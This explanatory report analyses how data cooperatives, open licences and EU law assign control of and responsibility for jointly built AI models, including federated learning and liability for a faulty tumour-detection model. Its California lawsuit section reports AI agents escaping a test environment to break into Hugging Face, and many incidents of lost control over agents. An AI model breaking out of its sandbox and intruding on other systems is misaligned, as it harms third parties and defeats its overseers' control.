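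How easily a rule can be changed depends on whether it is in the statutes. Changing the statutes takes three-quarters of the votes cast at READ-COOP and two-thirds at MIDATA. A safety rule in READ-COOP's internal board regulations would be much easier to drop. The board has at most five members, needs more than half of them present and decides by majority, so two directors could be enough to drop the rule.

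### The price of a vote

A share in READ-COOP costs €250. A person needs one share and gets one vote. An organisation gets one vote for every four shares, up to five votes for 20 shares. A university therefore pays €5,000 for the maximum five votes, while an individual historian pays €250 for one. Investors, such as research funders that don't use the service themselves, need more than 1,000 shares to get five votes.

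The preamble to the EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, calls for members to have equal control but allows weighted voting. READ-COOP weights votes by capital, up to a low ceiling, and not by data, so an archive that supplies a million pages gets no extra votes for them in the general meeting. In Malkani's skin-image network, by contrast, the centre with most of the images could determine the merged model.

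The rules on attendance are looser. For ordinary decisions, using members who hold a quarter of the voting rights must be present. If too few come, Article 25 lets those present decide after half an hour, provided the invitation announced this. In a cooperative with 200 votes, a meeting that needed 50 votes present could go ahead with ten, and six could carry a motion. The statutes can't show how often this happens or whether the board follows the rules. The minutes and attendance lists, which Article 28 requires READ-COOP to keep for at least five years, would be better evidence.

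Each MIDATA member buys a share for 40 Swiss francs and has one vote. But Article 9 lets people open a data account without joining, so the cooperative pools data from some people who have no vote. MIDATA's board can reject an applicant without giving a reason. At READ-COOP, a rejected applicant can take an objection to the general meeting.

Both cooperatives meet much of Bovens's definition of accountability. Members elect and can dismiss the directors. At READ-COOP they can also appoint someone to take directors to court. A tenth of the members can demand written information, which the board must supply within four weeks. But Article 27 allows the board to withhold information at a general meeting if it is "likely to cause damage" to the cooperative. This exception could matter for safety, because a report that a model is faulty might well cause such damage.

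Tapestry has not yet reached this stage. Its main page, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), offers data contributors "governance input" and places "initial governance & entity" in the roadmap phase that began in September 2026. Project Tapestry's *Work Groups* makes the Governance and Participation group responsible for decision rights, credit for contributions and safeguards against capture by one participant. The AI Alliance advertises its projects generally as free of inflexible "rule by committee". That may attract contributors who dislike committee work, but it could also leave decisions to the coordinator.

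### Leaving with the data but not the influence

MIDATA's rules on data are the most protective of the four. Article 5 requires express and informed consent ("ausdrückliche und informierte Einwilligung") before the cooperative or anyone else can use a person's data, even in anonymised form. Account holders can export and delete their data. The cooperative doesn't let people sell access to their records through its services, because its founders considered such incentives ethically problematic. If the cooperative dissolves, it must delete all the data it holds.

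Article 4 gives account holders the right to delete their data from the platform. If a research partner has already trained a model on the data, deleting them does not change the model's weights, and the statutes give the account holder no claim over the model. Resigning as a member is a separate step that requires three months' notice before the end of the year and brings no refund.

READ-COOP's articles specify when a departing member gets its money back. A member must give a full financial year's notice, so one that resigns in March 2027 leaves at the end of 2028. The general meeting should approve that year's accounts by June 2029, and the cooperative then has six months to pay. The member could wait until the end of 2029 for its €250 or €5,000, or longer if the payment would push the cooperative's capital below €30,000. It can leave sooner by transferring its shares, if the board agrees.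 The articles don't cover what the member's documents have contributed to a model.

Each contributor to BigScience's BLOOM model grants users an irrevocable copyright licence, so a participant that leaves cannot withdraw its part from those who have built on the model. This licence does not cover the training data. A separate BigScience contract, the *Data Provider-Host Agreement*, covers datasets that some institutions license for research and others host. It treats text as "human-centric data" and recognises that the people the text concerns have their own rights.

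The AI Alliance's technical website, *Project Tapestry*, lists a "right to exit" among the things that countries and companies need. Tapestry's design keeps sensitive data at each participant's site, so a participant that leaves still has its records. It also owns any derivative model it has made. The base model is harder to deal with because it already incorporates that participant's updates.

The three hospitals in the earlier example of federated averaging show why a leaver's influence is hard to remove. They held 600, 300 and 100 records, and their values of 1.0, 2.0 and 6.0 merged into 1.8. If the smallest hospital leaves straight after that round, the coordinator can recalculate:

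(600 × 1.0 + 300 × 2.0) / 900 ≈ 1.33

This works only if the coordinator kept the separate updates, which secure aggregation would have hidden from it. It also stops working once the next round begins, because the two remaining hospitals train from 1.8 and the third hospital's influence spreads into their updates. Removing that influence completely would mean going back to the round before the third hospital joined and training again. A useful exit clause would therefore have to name who keeps the old versions and who pays for the retraining.

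Potential contributors to Tapestry also need to know which rules apply to their data. On its main page, Tapestry asks them to describe each dataset's origin and owner, licence, personal information, quality, location and permitted uses. One task for September to November 2026 was to turn the version 0.1 data requirements into "a working framework that partners can sign on to". Submitting the AI Alliance's *Training data proposals* form does not "create a commitment by either party". The terms in the Project Tapestry code repository place all data contributions under a permissive public licence, but the project also invites owners of data that "don't have to be fully open" to agree on special handling, which an archive with restricted records would want in writing before contributing.

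### Who can release a new version

READ-COOP's board can hand daily business to managing directors, with listed exceptions that include contracts above €50,000 and recurring obligations of more than €4,000 a month. Releasing a new recognition model isn't on the list, so a managing director could approve one that changes results for every user without a board decision. Members could change this through Article 24, which lets them adopt principles of business policy that the board must pursue. One such principle could be that every model has to pass a published test.

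At MIDATA, the general meeting elects a data ethics council of three to seven people, none of whom may sit on the board. The council reviews the ethical quality of services and research projects, and if its members disagree, it should report both majority and minority opinions. This would include a project to train a model on members' data, but no article requires a second review when the model changes. The council can only make recommendations to the board, and its strongest power is to call an extraordinary general meeting.

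BigScience reserves the right to update the model remotely, alter its output and restrict use that violates the licence. The licence does not oblige BigScience to do any of these things, and it sets no test that an update must pass. Users must make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". BigScience may be unable to exercise its rights, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on a computer that BigScience cannot reach.

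In Tapestry, the group for base model training merges updates, and a separate group for evaluation and certification handles safety tests and release gates. If the second group can refuse a release, this arrangement would meet the condition from the reviewing example that a reviewer must be able to stop the model. However, the technical website still calls all eight groups "provisional".

Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small software prototype, covers merging in more detail. A coordinator rejects updates below a minimum quality and limits how much any one participant can affect the base model. Both rules address problems that Malkani measured, but someone has to choose the minimum and the limit, and that person has much the same power as whoever picks the merging rule. On its main page, Project Tapestry promises training "with no single authority over the run", but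 the coordinator governs the base model in the prototype, and the same page describes technical integration as centralised. The prototype's documentation does not claim to offer "production governance".

Rejecting an update is also the only small sanction in any of these documents. Ostrom found that long-lived groups start with very light penalties, but the two sets of statutes provide only for expulsion. Before expelling a member, READ-COOP must hear its case and, if it has neglected its obligations, must first have warned it in writing. The member can appeal to the general meeting. MIDATA also allows an appeal, within 30 days. Neither cooperative can suspend a careless member for a month or reduce its votes. Hansmann would expect members to be reluctant to expel one another, so they may do nothing.

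### Thirteen forbidden uses

BigScience's licence contains the fullest statement of values among the four. It draws on the project's Ethical Charter, a separate document that represents the values of the BigScience community. Under Attachment A, users agree not to use the model or its derivatives:

1. to break any applicable law;
2. to exploit or harm minors;
3. to create or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
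4. to create or spread personal information that could help someone harm an individual;
5. to create or spread content without disclosing that a machine generated it;
6. to defame, disparage or harass others;
7. to impersonate others;
8. for fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create or change a binding obligation;
9. to discriminate against or harm people because of their social behaviour or their known or predicted personality;
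10. to exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as its age or disability, by distorting people's behaviour in a way that is likely to harm someone;
11. to discriminate on the basis of legally protected characteristics;
12. "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation";
13. for justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, such as predicting who will commit a crime.

The third restriction depends on the user's purpose, so a person who spreads a falsehood by mistake doesn't break it. The ninth and eleventh also cover uses that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the user intended. The twelfth applies regardless of purpose or effect, so a hospital that used BLOOM to help doctors read medical results would be in breach even if thorough testing had shown that it helped.

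The BLOOM licence came out of "several conversations between many of the BigScience participants", yjernite explained on behalf of BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher replied that the fifth restriction would affect the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. He could object in the thread, but the licence has no procedure for users to get a restriction changed. BigCode, a project that builds models for programming code, adapted the licence. Its explanatory page, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, includes the question of why BigCode should decide which uses are appropriate.

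Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derivative must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the next user. Derivatives include new models trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes a later version of the license that also lets people redistribute the model under any contract they like if they keep the restrictions. Evidence from released models is needed to determine whether the terms survive repeated copying.

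Even on paper, enforcement is weak. The licence defines the licensor as the participants of BigScience, along with anybody who has rights in the model or distributes it. Many parties may therefore have reason to object to a forbidden use, but none has a duty to look for one. The only permission that ends automatically is the patent licence, which ends if the user files a patent lawsuit. A user who breaks a restriction may lose the protection of the copyright licence, but somebody would have to go to court to establish that. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, observes that developers know "terms in a text file don't bring down bolts of lightning". Lawyers cost money, and a successful lawsuit may produce little more than a promise to stop. He concludes that such terms sometimes fail, not that they are worthless.

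The licence restrictions also leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They limit what people may do with it, but everyone has the same weights whether or not they comply. A model constitution, such as the Swiss AI Charter, is instead meant to shape the model's answers.

Tapestry plans to avoid a single list of values as far as possible. Each participant would train a derivative model to follow its own norms, and the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* event page promises that these choices "never leak into the shared global base". This is a sensible answer to Hansmann's problem of owners who want different things, because participants no longer have to agree on everything. But the base model can't be free of values, since participants also train it on their own texts, and an update can carry the attitudes in those texts even if later adjustments stay in the derivative models. The hardest part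 is deciding which parts of safety should be "universal base constraints" and which each participant should choose, and Project Tapestry's *Sovereign Alignment Work Group* lists this as an open question. Whoever settles it will determine how much protection a participant can remove from its own model.

### A faulty model under each set of rules

Suppose a hospital consortium had copied one of these documents, and a nurse noticed that the shared model was missing tumours in one group of patients.

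Under READ-COOP's rules, the nurse's hospital could cite Article 16, which obliges the board to ensure that services "are properly performed". This is the closest either set of statutes comes to a safety duty, but it sets no deadline and does not mention testing or withdrawal. The hospital might hesitate to warn others, because Article 12 forbids members to reveal information that could harm the cooperative. Article 12 also has a public-interest exception that should cover a dangerous model, but the hospital would have to judge for itself whether it applied. The patients would have no right to ask the board anything, because they are not members.

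Under MIDATA's rules, the hospital could turn to an independent ethics council, which could recommend withdrawing the model and, if the board refused, take the matter to the members. The board has eight weeks to call an extraordinary meeting, and members must get at least 20 days' notice. That may be fast enough for a dispute about research policy, but it is far too slow for a model that is missing tumours, so withdrawing it quickly would depend on the board acting voluntarily.

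Under BigScience's licence, the hospital would be at fault because it used the model for medicine. Even for a permitted use, paragraph 6 makes users "accountable" for the output, paragraph 9 offers the model without warranty, and paragraph 10 excludes contributors' liability as far as the law allows. A company that redistributes the model may offer its own guarantee, but must then protect the contributors against any resulting claims. "Accountable" means much less here than it does for Bovens, because the licence names nobody to whom users must explain anything. Tapestry assigns responsibility for testing before release, but its closest equivalent to a channel for the nurse's report is the deployment group's responsibility for "adoption feedback loops".

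The cooperatives' statutes also limit members' liability more clearly than they assign responsibility for preventing harm. Only the cooperative's own assets cover its debts, so a READ-COOP member risks no more than its shares, and a MIDATA member risks 40 francs. Limited liability helps attract members, and few hospitals would join a consortium without it. But it also makes free riding more likely because members have less financial reason to look for defects, although they would still suffer if a tool they rely on stopped working.

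READ-COOP's audit rules offer a working example of such a duty. The Austrian Raiffeisen Association, a cooperative auditing body, appoints an outside auditor. Article 16 then requires the board to "remedy deficiencies identified in the audit report" and report back to the association, which can check that it has done so. A consortium could write the same clause for its AI model, with an outside body appointing a tester, and could also let the tester suspend the model until the board has repaired it.

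## Whom the law holds responsible for a jointly built model

Suppose five hospitals, coordinated by a university, use federated learning to train a model to detect tumours in scans, and the six partners release it for use in clinics. The model then misses tumours in younger women, and one patient learns of her cancer a year late. If the partners' agreement contains as little about incidents as the charters of READ-COOP, MIDATA and BigScience, she has to rely on the law.

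In the EU, who is responsible for a jointly built model depends on the law in question. The AI Act places duties on whoever releases a model, data protection law on whoever decides how to use personal data, and product liability law on whoever makes a defective product. These may be three different sets of people.

### The coordinator as provider

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, assigns the duties for a general-purpose model to its "provider". This is the person, authority or "other body" that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if different organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is "usually the coordinator", but it may be the consortium itself. A website that only hosts the weights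 isn't the provider.

This rule gives regulators a party to contact, which partly addresses the problem of many hands. But that party may have little power. In a consortium whose members set the training goal and the merging rule, a university that only runs the software could bear the legal duties for decisions it didn't make. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

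The Act can apply to a shared model even if the partners keep it to themselves. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if an organisation uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. This could include a language model that hospitals share and use in treating patients.

The tumour model is outside these particular rules because it isn't general-purpose. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes this test is still excluded if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

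If the six partners built a large language model instead, the university would probably be its provider, but that alone wouldn't make it fully responsible for safety. Ordinary providers mainly have to document the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. When developers average or merge weights, the guidelines add up the computing used for all the models involved. Six partners that each used 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold, would therefore exceed it with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵.

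Above that line, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a provider to allocate four jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code is written for a single provider with its own management. A consortium could divide the jobs among its members, which would give it the named duties that the charters lack, but the provider would still answer to the Commission for all four.

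### Modifiers and open-source projects

Someone who alters a released model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is 10²⁴ operations. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure must instead use a threshold of a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. In this example, not knowing the figure lowers the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²², a thirtieth of what it would otherwise be. A consortium that publishes its training figures therefore makes it easier for others to adapt its model without becoming providers.

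The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case all the systemic-risk duties apply. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the computing threshold. People can weaken a model's safeguards with far less computing, so many who do this will not count as providers. The test is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that a change that used little computing had significantly altered the risk.

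Within a consortium, updates made on the provider's behalf count as part of the original model. A Project Tapestry participant that trained a derivative model for its own country, on its own behalf, would be a modifier and would have to apply the one-third test.

Open-source projects whose models don't have systemic risk need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, charge nothing for access, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A platform cooperative that offers a model only through its own paid website doesn't qualify.

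The guidelines allow a licence to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. Some of the 13 restrictions in the BLOOM licence might qualify, such as the ban on predicting who will commit a crime. The ban on spreading machine-written text without disclosure, which applies whatever the text is for, is harder to fit into that exception.

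The Act's justification for these exemptions, that publishing a model brings transparency, is weak for a consortium. Published weights don't show who tested the merged model, what the tests found or who approved the release, and an exempt provider may skip the technical documentation, which includes the testing process and its results.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. A small association that coordinates a consortium on €2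 million a year could in theory be fined more than seven times its budget, so its members would be wise to agree beforehand on how they would share a fine.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office prefers technical discussions and may use its formal powers, including fines, where these are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These let outsiders raise concerns, which they cannot do when a group is accountable only to its members.

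The tumour model comes under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover many medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point.

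Until then, the main safety duties for the tumour model come from the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after release and generally to report serious incidents within 15 days. Hospitals that make a device for their own patients can avoid many of the rules, but not if they transfer it to another legal entity. The university makes such a transfer when it sends the merged model to five hospitals, so someone has to register as the manufacturer. For a shared diagnostic model, the regulation now assigns safety responsibility more firmly than the AI Act does.

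### Joint controllers who never see the records

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" decides why and how to process personal data. Article 26 makes organisations joint controllers if they decide this together. They must agree on who handles which GDPR duties, such as answering patients' requests, and tell patients the main points of the agreement. Patients can exercise their rights against any of them, whatever the agreement says.

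The five hospitals and the university jointly decide the purpose and method of the training, so they are probably joint controllers for it. Each hospital remains the sole controller of its ordinary patient files. The university can be a joint controller even though it never receives a patient record. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the Court of Justice held that joint controllers need not all have access to the data.

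If the partners break the GDPR while training the model and a patient suffers damage as a result, Article 82 lets her claim the full amount from any controller responsible. That controller can then recover the others' shares. But Article 82 covers only harm from unlawful processing, so if a lawfully trained model misses a tumour, the patient diagnosed late may have no GDPR claim.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, cautioned in a 2025 *TechDispatch* briefing that federated learning may expose personal data, although developers often promote it as a way to avoid sharing such data. Keeping records at their source reduces the data that partners exchange, but an attacker may still be able to infer something about individuals from the updates, such as whether a particular person's record was used in training.

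A finished model can also contain personal data. *Opinion 28/2024* of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data from the weights or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, and developers have to demonstrate anonymity for each model.

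One member's mistake can therefore affect the whole consortium. If one hospital had no legal basis for using its records, a regulator could restrict the shared model or, in a serious case, order the partners to erase it. The same opinion weakens the assumption that people who leave have no claim on a trained model. If their data can be recovered from the weights, their right to erasure may extend to the model, and the partners would face the retraining problem that the exit clauses do not address.

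### Data cooperatives in EU law

The Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU law, recognises data cooperatives as one kind of "data intermediation service", a go-between for people who hold data and those who want to use it. Members can be individuals, one-person businesses, or small and medium-sized companies. The cooperative's main aims must be to help members exercise their rights, discuss the purposes for which others may use their data, and negotiate terms.

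The five hospitals wouldn't qualify, since large or publicly controlled institutions are not small companies. Their patients could set up a cooperative that would qualify. It would have to notify a national authority and act in its members' best interest when helping them use their rights. Members would keep their individual rights under the GDPR, so a member who was outvoted on sharing data could still refuse or withdraw consent.

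However, the Act bars an intermediary from using the data for its own purposes and requires it to run the service through a separate legal entity. A patients' cooperative registered as an intermediary could negotiate with the university over training, but its members would need a second organisation to train the tumour model on the pooled records. The rule protects people from an intermediary with its own interest in their data, but it also writes into law the gap between layers that Garrido-Merchán describes.

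The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would move the rules on intermediaries into the Data Act and make registration voluntary. It would also narrow the definition of personal data so that information might count as personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way of identifying anybody. A coordinator that receives only updates could then argue more easily that it processes no personal data. The part of the package on AI became law in July 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments to the GDPR and the Data Act were still under negotiation.

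### Claiming compensation for a defective model

The patient's best claim is probably under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and certain other damage without proof of carelessness, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, the directive says that its failure to do so counts as evidence that it is defective. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that fails to flag a tumour.

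If several parties are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. Suppose the patient's damages come to €600,000 and a court finds all six partners liable. She can collect the whole sum from the university, which can then try to recover €100,000 from each hospital if national law or their agreement divides the cost equally. If one hospital is bankrupt, the other partners, rather than the patient, bear that loss. No contract can limit her claim, so disclaimers like those in BigScience's licence would not affect it. A cooperative's limited liability would still protect its members, but a hospital that is itself a manufacturer would be liable in its own right.

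It is less clear whether all six count as manufacturers. The definition covers a legal person that develops a product, has one made, puts its name on one or makes one for its own use. Unlike the AI Act, it has no category for an "other body", so a consortium that exists only as a contract can't be a manufacturer and the patient has to sue its members. The directive also makes manufacturers of components liable, and software updates count as components. A court would have to decide whether a set of weight changes that one hospital sends for merging is a component too. The hospital could argue that it supplied only information, which is not a product under the directive.

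The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Non-profit suppliers will usually benefit from this exclusion, but a public hospital can't qualify on the basis of its public funding alone, because the directive treats products made for publicly funded services as commercial. A project that publishes its model's weights but withholds the source code may not qualify either. The table shows how the patient's position could change depending on how the partners release the model.

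| How the model reached the patient | Likely liability under the directive |
|---|---|
| The university releases it under its own name for use in the five hospitals | The university, and any hospital that a court considers a co-developer |
| The partners publish it as non-commercial open-source software, and a company builds it into a scanner | The company, but not the partners |
| The partners publish it in the same way, and a sixth hospital downloads and uses it unchanged | Possibly nobody; the patient may have to prove negligence by the sixth hospital |
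| One hospital substantially alters it without the partners' consent and supplies it to others | That hospital, unless the defect lies in a part it didn't alter |

In the third row, product liability comes closest to leaving nobody responsible, as some fear shared control will do. This happens because the model is released openly and non-commercially, and a single university that published a model on the same terms would have the same protection.

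The patient also needs evidence. Under the directive, once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the partners to disclose the relevant material they hold, and it will presume a defect if they refuse. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely and that it is a likely cause of her injury. She doesn't have to identify the hospital whose update went wrong. The partners may need to identify it to divide the compensation among themselves, but they may be unable to if they used secure aggregation.

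Liability also affects the incentive to test. In the earlier example of ten hospitals and a check costing 3, patients bore 8 of the expected loss of 10, so the group had no financial reason to check. If patients can recover the 8, checking becomes worthwhile for the group again. A hospital that expected to pay the entire 8 and recover nothing from the others would gain even by checking alone. But if hospitals can recover from one another, each one's expected loss goes back to 1, less than the check costs. Sharing liability fairly therefore brings back free riding, and the partners still have to assign testing to someone.

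The directive explicitly creates no duty to supply updates, though a manufacturer that can still update its product is liable if damage results from the lack of an update needed for safety. It also doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with the lawmaker Brando Benifei, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

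The revised rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major retraining in 2027 could bring an older shared model under the new rules. Each member state must also pass its own law. According to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Austria, where READ-COOP is based, still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

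No court has applied the new directive, and the Commission has had its powers under the AI Act for only four months. The texts are good evidence of whom a patient may sue and which defences the partners can't use, but a poor guide to what will happen in practice. Judges may disagree on whether an update is a component, a case may take too long for the patient to see it through, and hospitals may respond to the risk by testing more, buying insurance or refusing to join.

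### One company in a California court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its AI agents left a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. He wants the court to order a stop to the practices and to make each defendant give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for every violation. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

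Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. He didn't have to establish which of several independent organisations had designed the test, run the agents or failed to watch them. If six partners had shared those tasks, he would probably have needed evidence from each before deciding whom to sue.

If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, a company can be hard to question even when it is the only defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's claim that the company answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. A consortium's members, by contrast, might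 at least have reason to give evidence against each other.

Bonta relied on general state law because the United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's provider rules or the EU's product liability directive. An American patient harmed by a shared model would mostly depend on state injury law. States differ on whether software is a product, and many have limited joint liability, so a defendant may owe only its own share of the damages. If a court in such a state put half the blame on a university that couldn't pay, the patient could lose half her compensation, even if the other defendants included five hospitals that could pay.

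## Case histories of data cooperatives and a cooperative that owns its models

Most laws on shared models are too new to have an enforcement record, but a few cooperatives have operated for years. Most of them pool data that others can use to train models, and one, READ-COOP, also trains its own. Their histories give some idea of whether people who jointly own an organisation also control the models that come out of it.

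### Data cooperatives and models trained elsewhere

Fink warns that some organisations called data cooperatives have no legal cooperative behind them and are really another kind of data intermediary. MIDATA is legally a cooperative. onlineinfo.ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, a company record from June 2026, lists it as an active Genossenschaft, the Swiss legal form for cooperatives. Swiss researchers founded it in 2015, according to *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025). Fink says that Salus Coop, a Spanish health-data cooperative, was also set up under cooperative law.

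MIDATA's *My Data* explains that the Swiss cooperative helps people elsewhere found regional or national cooperatives that share its platform. Fink thinks health cooperatives like this may be the most successful data cooperatives so far. Members can change their permissions at any time and see who is using their data and why.

Fink's account of what members do also covers electing leaders, taking part in management decisions and receiving benefits. It doesn't include decisions about models trained on the data, and MIDATA's statutes give account holders no claim over such models.

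The Open Algorithms approach, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could extend members' control. Outsiders send their algorithms to the cooperative, which runs them on its own machines so that the data never leave. Fink presents this as a way to let members withdraw access whenever they like. It would also let a cooperative refuse a training job or keep the resulting weights, if it could afford the computers for training.

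Funding is a serious obstacle for data cooperatives. Fink found little information on whether they can cover their costs. Some rely on membership fees and others on start-up money from foundations or companies, while MIDATA hopes to earn income from outside users of its data. Those users want large datasets, which are hard to build without a strong incentive for people to join. A cooperative that depends on a research partner's fees has little leverage to demand a say over the partner's model as well.

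### Why creators' control stops at learning

Artists' organisations face the same limit. In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) distinguish three layers at which a creative community can control its work. Storage covers where the works are kept and who can access them. Circulation covers the terms on which they are shared, such as credit, payment and the right to withdraw. Learning covers who may train a model on the works and who then holds, adapts and governs it. Perry and colleagues argue that creators have established control over storage and circulation, but have gained only the right to consent at the learning layer.

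One example is the TRANSFER Data Trust, a member-owned cooperative that artists formed after a gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to them. Each studio keeps its own archive, and the studios link their archives so that a failure at one doesn't destroy the work. Members vote on stewardship every quarter and share out a commission on sales every year. They can withdraw a work from the archive but not from a model trained on it.

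The Choral Data Trust, a project of the London gallery Serpentine, came closer to being a cooperative that owns its models. It built a dataset with 15 British choirs specifically for training AI, appointed a data steward and worked out governance rules with legal advisers. Outside partners then trained models on the recordings for an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The choirs had agreed to the training, but they don't decide who may adapt the models, on what terms they circulate, or what happens to them after the exhibition.

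Consent and governance are easy to confuse. A choir that agrees to training makes one decision before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Later decisions, such as whether to license the model to an advertising company, may matter more to the singers. Perry and colleagues find that existing tools don't provide governance of these later decisions. Certification schemes check a training set after the fact, and machine-readable requests about how to use a work bind only developers who choose to honour them.

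They also doubt that better software would be enough. Engineers designed federated learning for thousands or millions of anonymous devices, whereas an artists' network might have twenty studios that know one another. Averaging the studios' updates could also smooth away the differences in style that made the artists want to work together. And someone has to maintain the model, which often means unpaid work by whoever can afford it.

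Perry and colleagues chose their examples from the arts to illustrate an argument, so the examples can't show how common the pattern is. In most of these projects, the group that governs the data also doesn't train the model, and that alone would explain the gap. A cooperative that does both is a better test.

### From EU grants to READ-COOP

READ-COOP, the Innsbruck cooperative that runs the text-recognition platform Transkribus, may be the only legally established cooperative that openly develops, hosts and promotes its own AI platform for others to use. Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other.

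The cooperative inherited a working product, Transkribus. Between 2013 and 2015, a project led by the Universitat Politècnica de València spent €2.4 million of European Commission money on methods for reading handwriting. A second project, READ, led by the University of Innsbruck, received €8.2 million between 2016 and 2019 to turn those methods into a public service. By early 2019, Transkribus had about 20,000 registered users and memoranda of understanding with more than 60 institutions and projects, but it was about to lose its funding.

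Günter Mühlberger, who led READ, had suggested a cooperative in the project's 2015 grant proposal. He argued that it could operate commercially while serving its members, and that nobody could speculate in its shares. Advisers from Austria's Raiffeisen cooperative banks helped plan it. Organisations that support university spin-outs were less keen, because they usually set up limited companies in which the university holds a stake.

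Twelve founders signed up on 1 July 2019, the day after the grant ended. They included the universities of Innsbruck and Greifswald, the French laboratory of the South Korean company Naver, and private individuals such as Mühlberger and Melissa Terras. Their shares and several large contracts, including work for the national archives of the Netherlands and Finland, provided the starting capital. The University of Innsbruck lent the cooperative office space and computers until it had an income.

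By October 2024, READ-COOP had 227 members in 30 countries, and four members had left since it began. Transkribus had 235,000 registered accounts and had processed 90 million images. Membership had grown to 255 by the 2025 annual meeting.

In October 2024, the cooperative had about one member for every thousand Transkribus accounts. This ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat, because one university's membership can represent many researchers and some accounts are probably inactive. But most people who use Transkribus have no vote, even though their corrections can help improve it.

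### Who pays for Transkribus

Members supply little of the running costs. An individual pays an annual fee of €62.50 and an institution pays €250. If 45% of the 227 members were individuals, as Terras and colleagues report, the fees came to roughly

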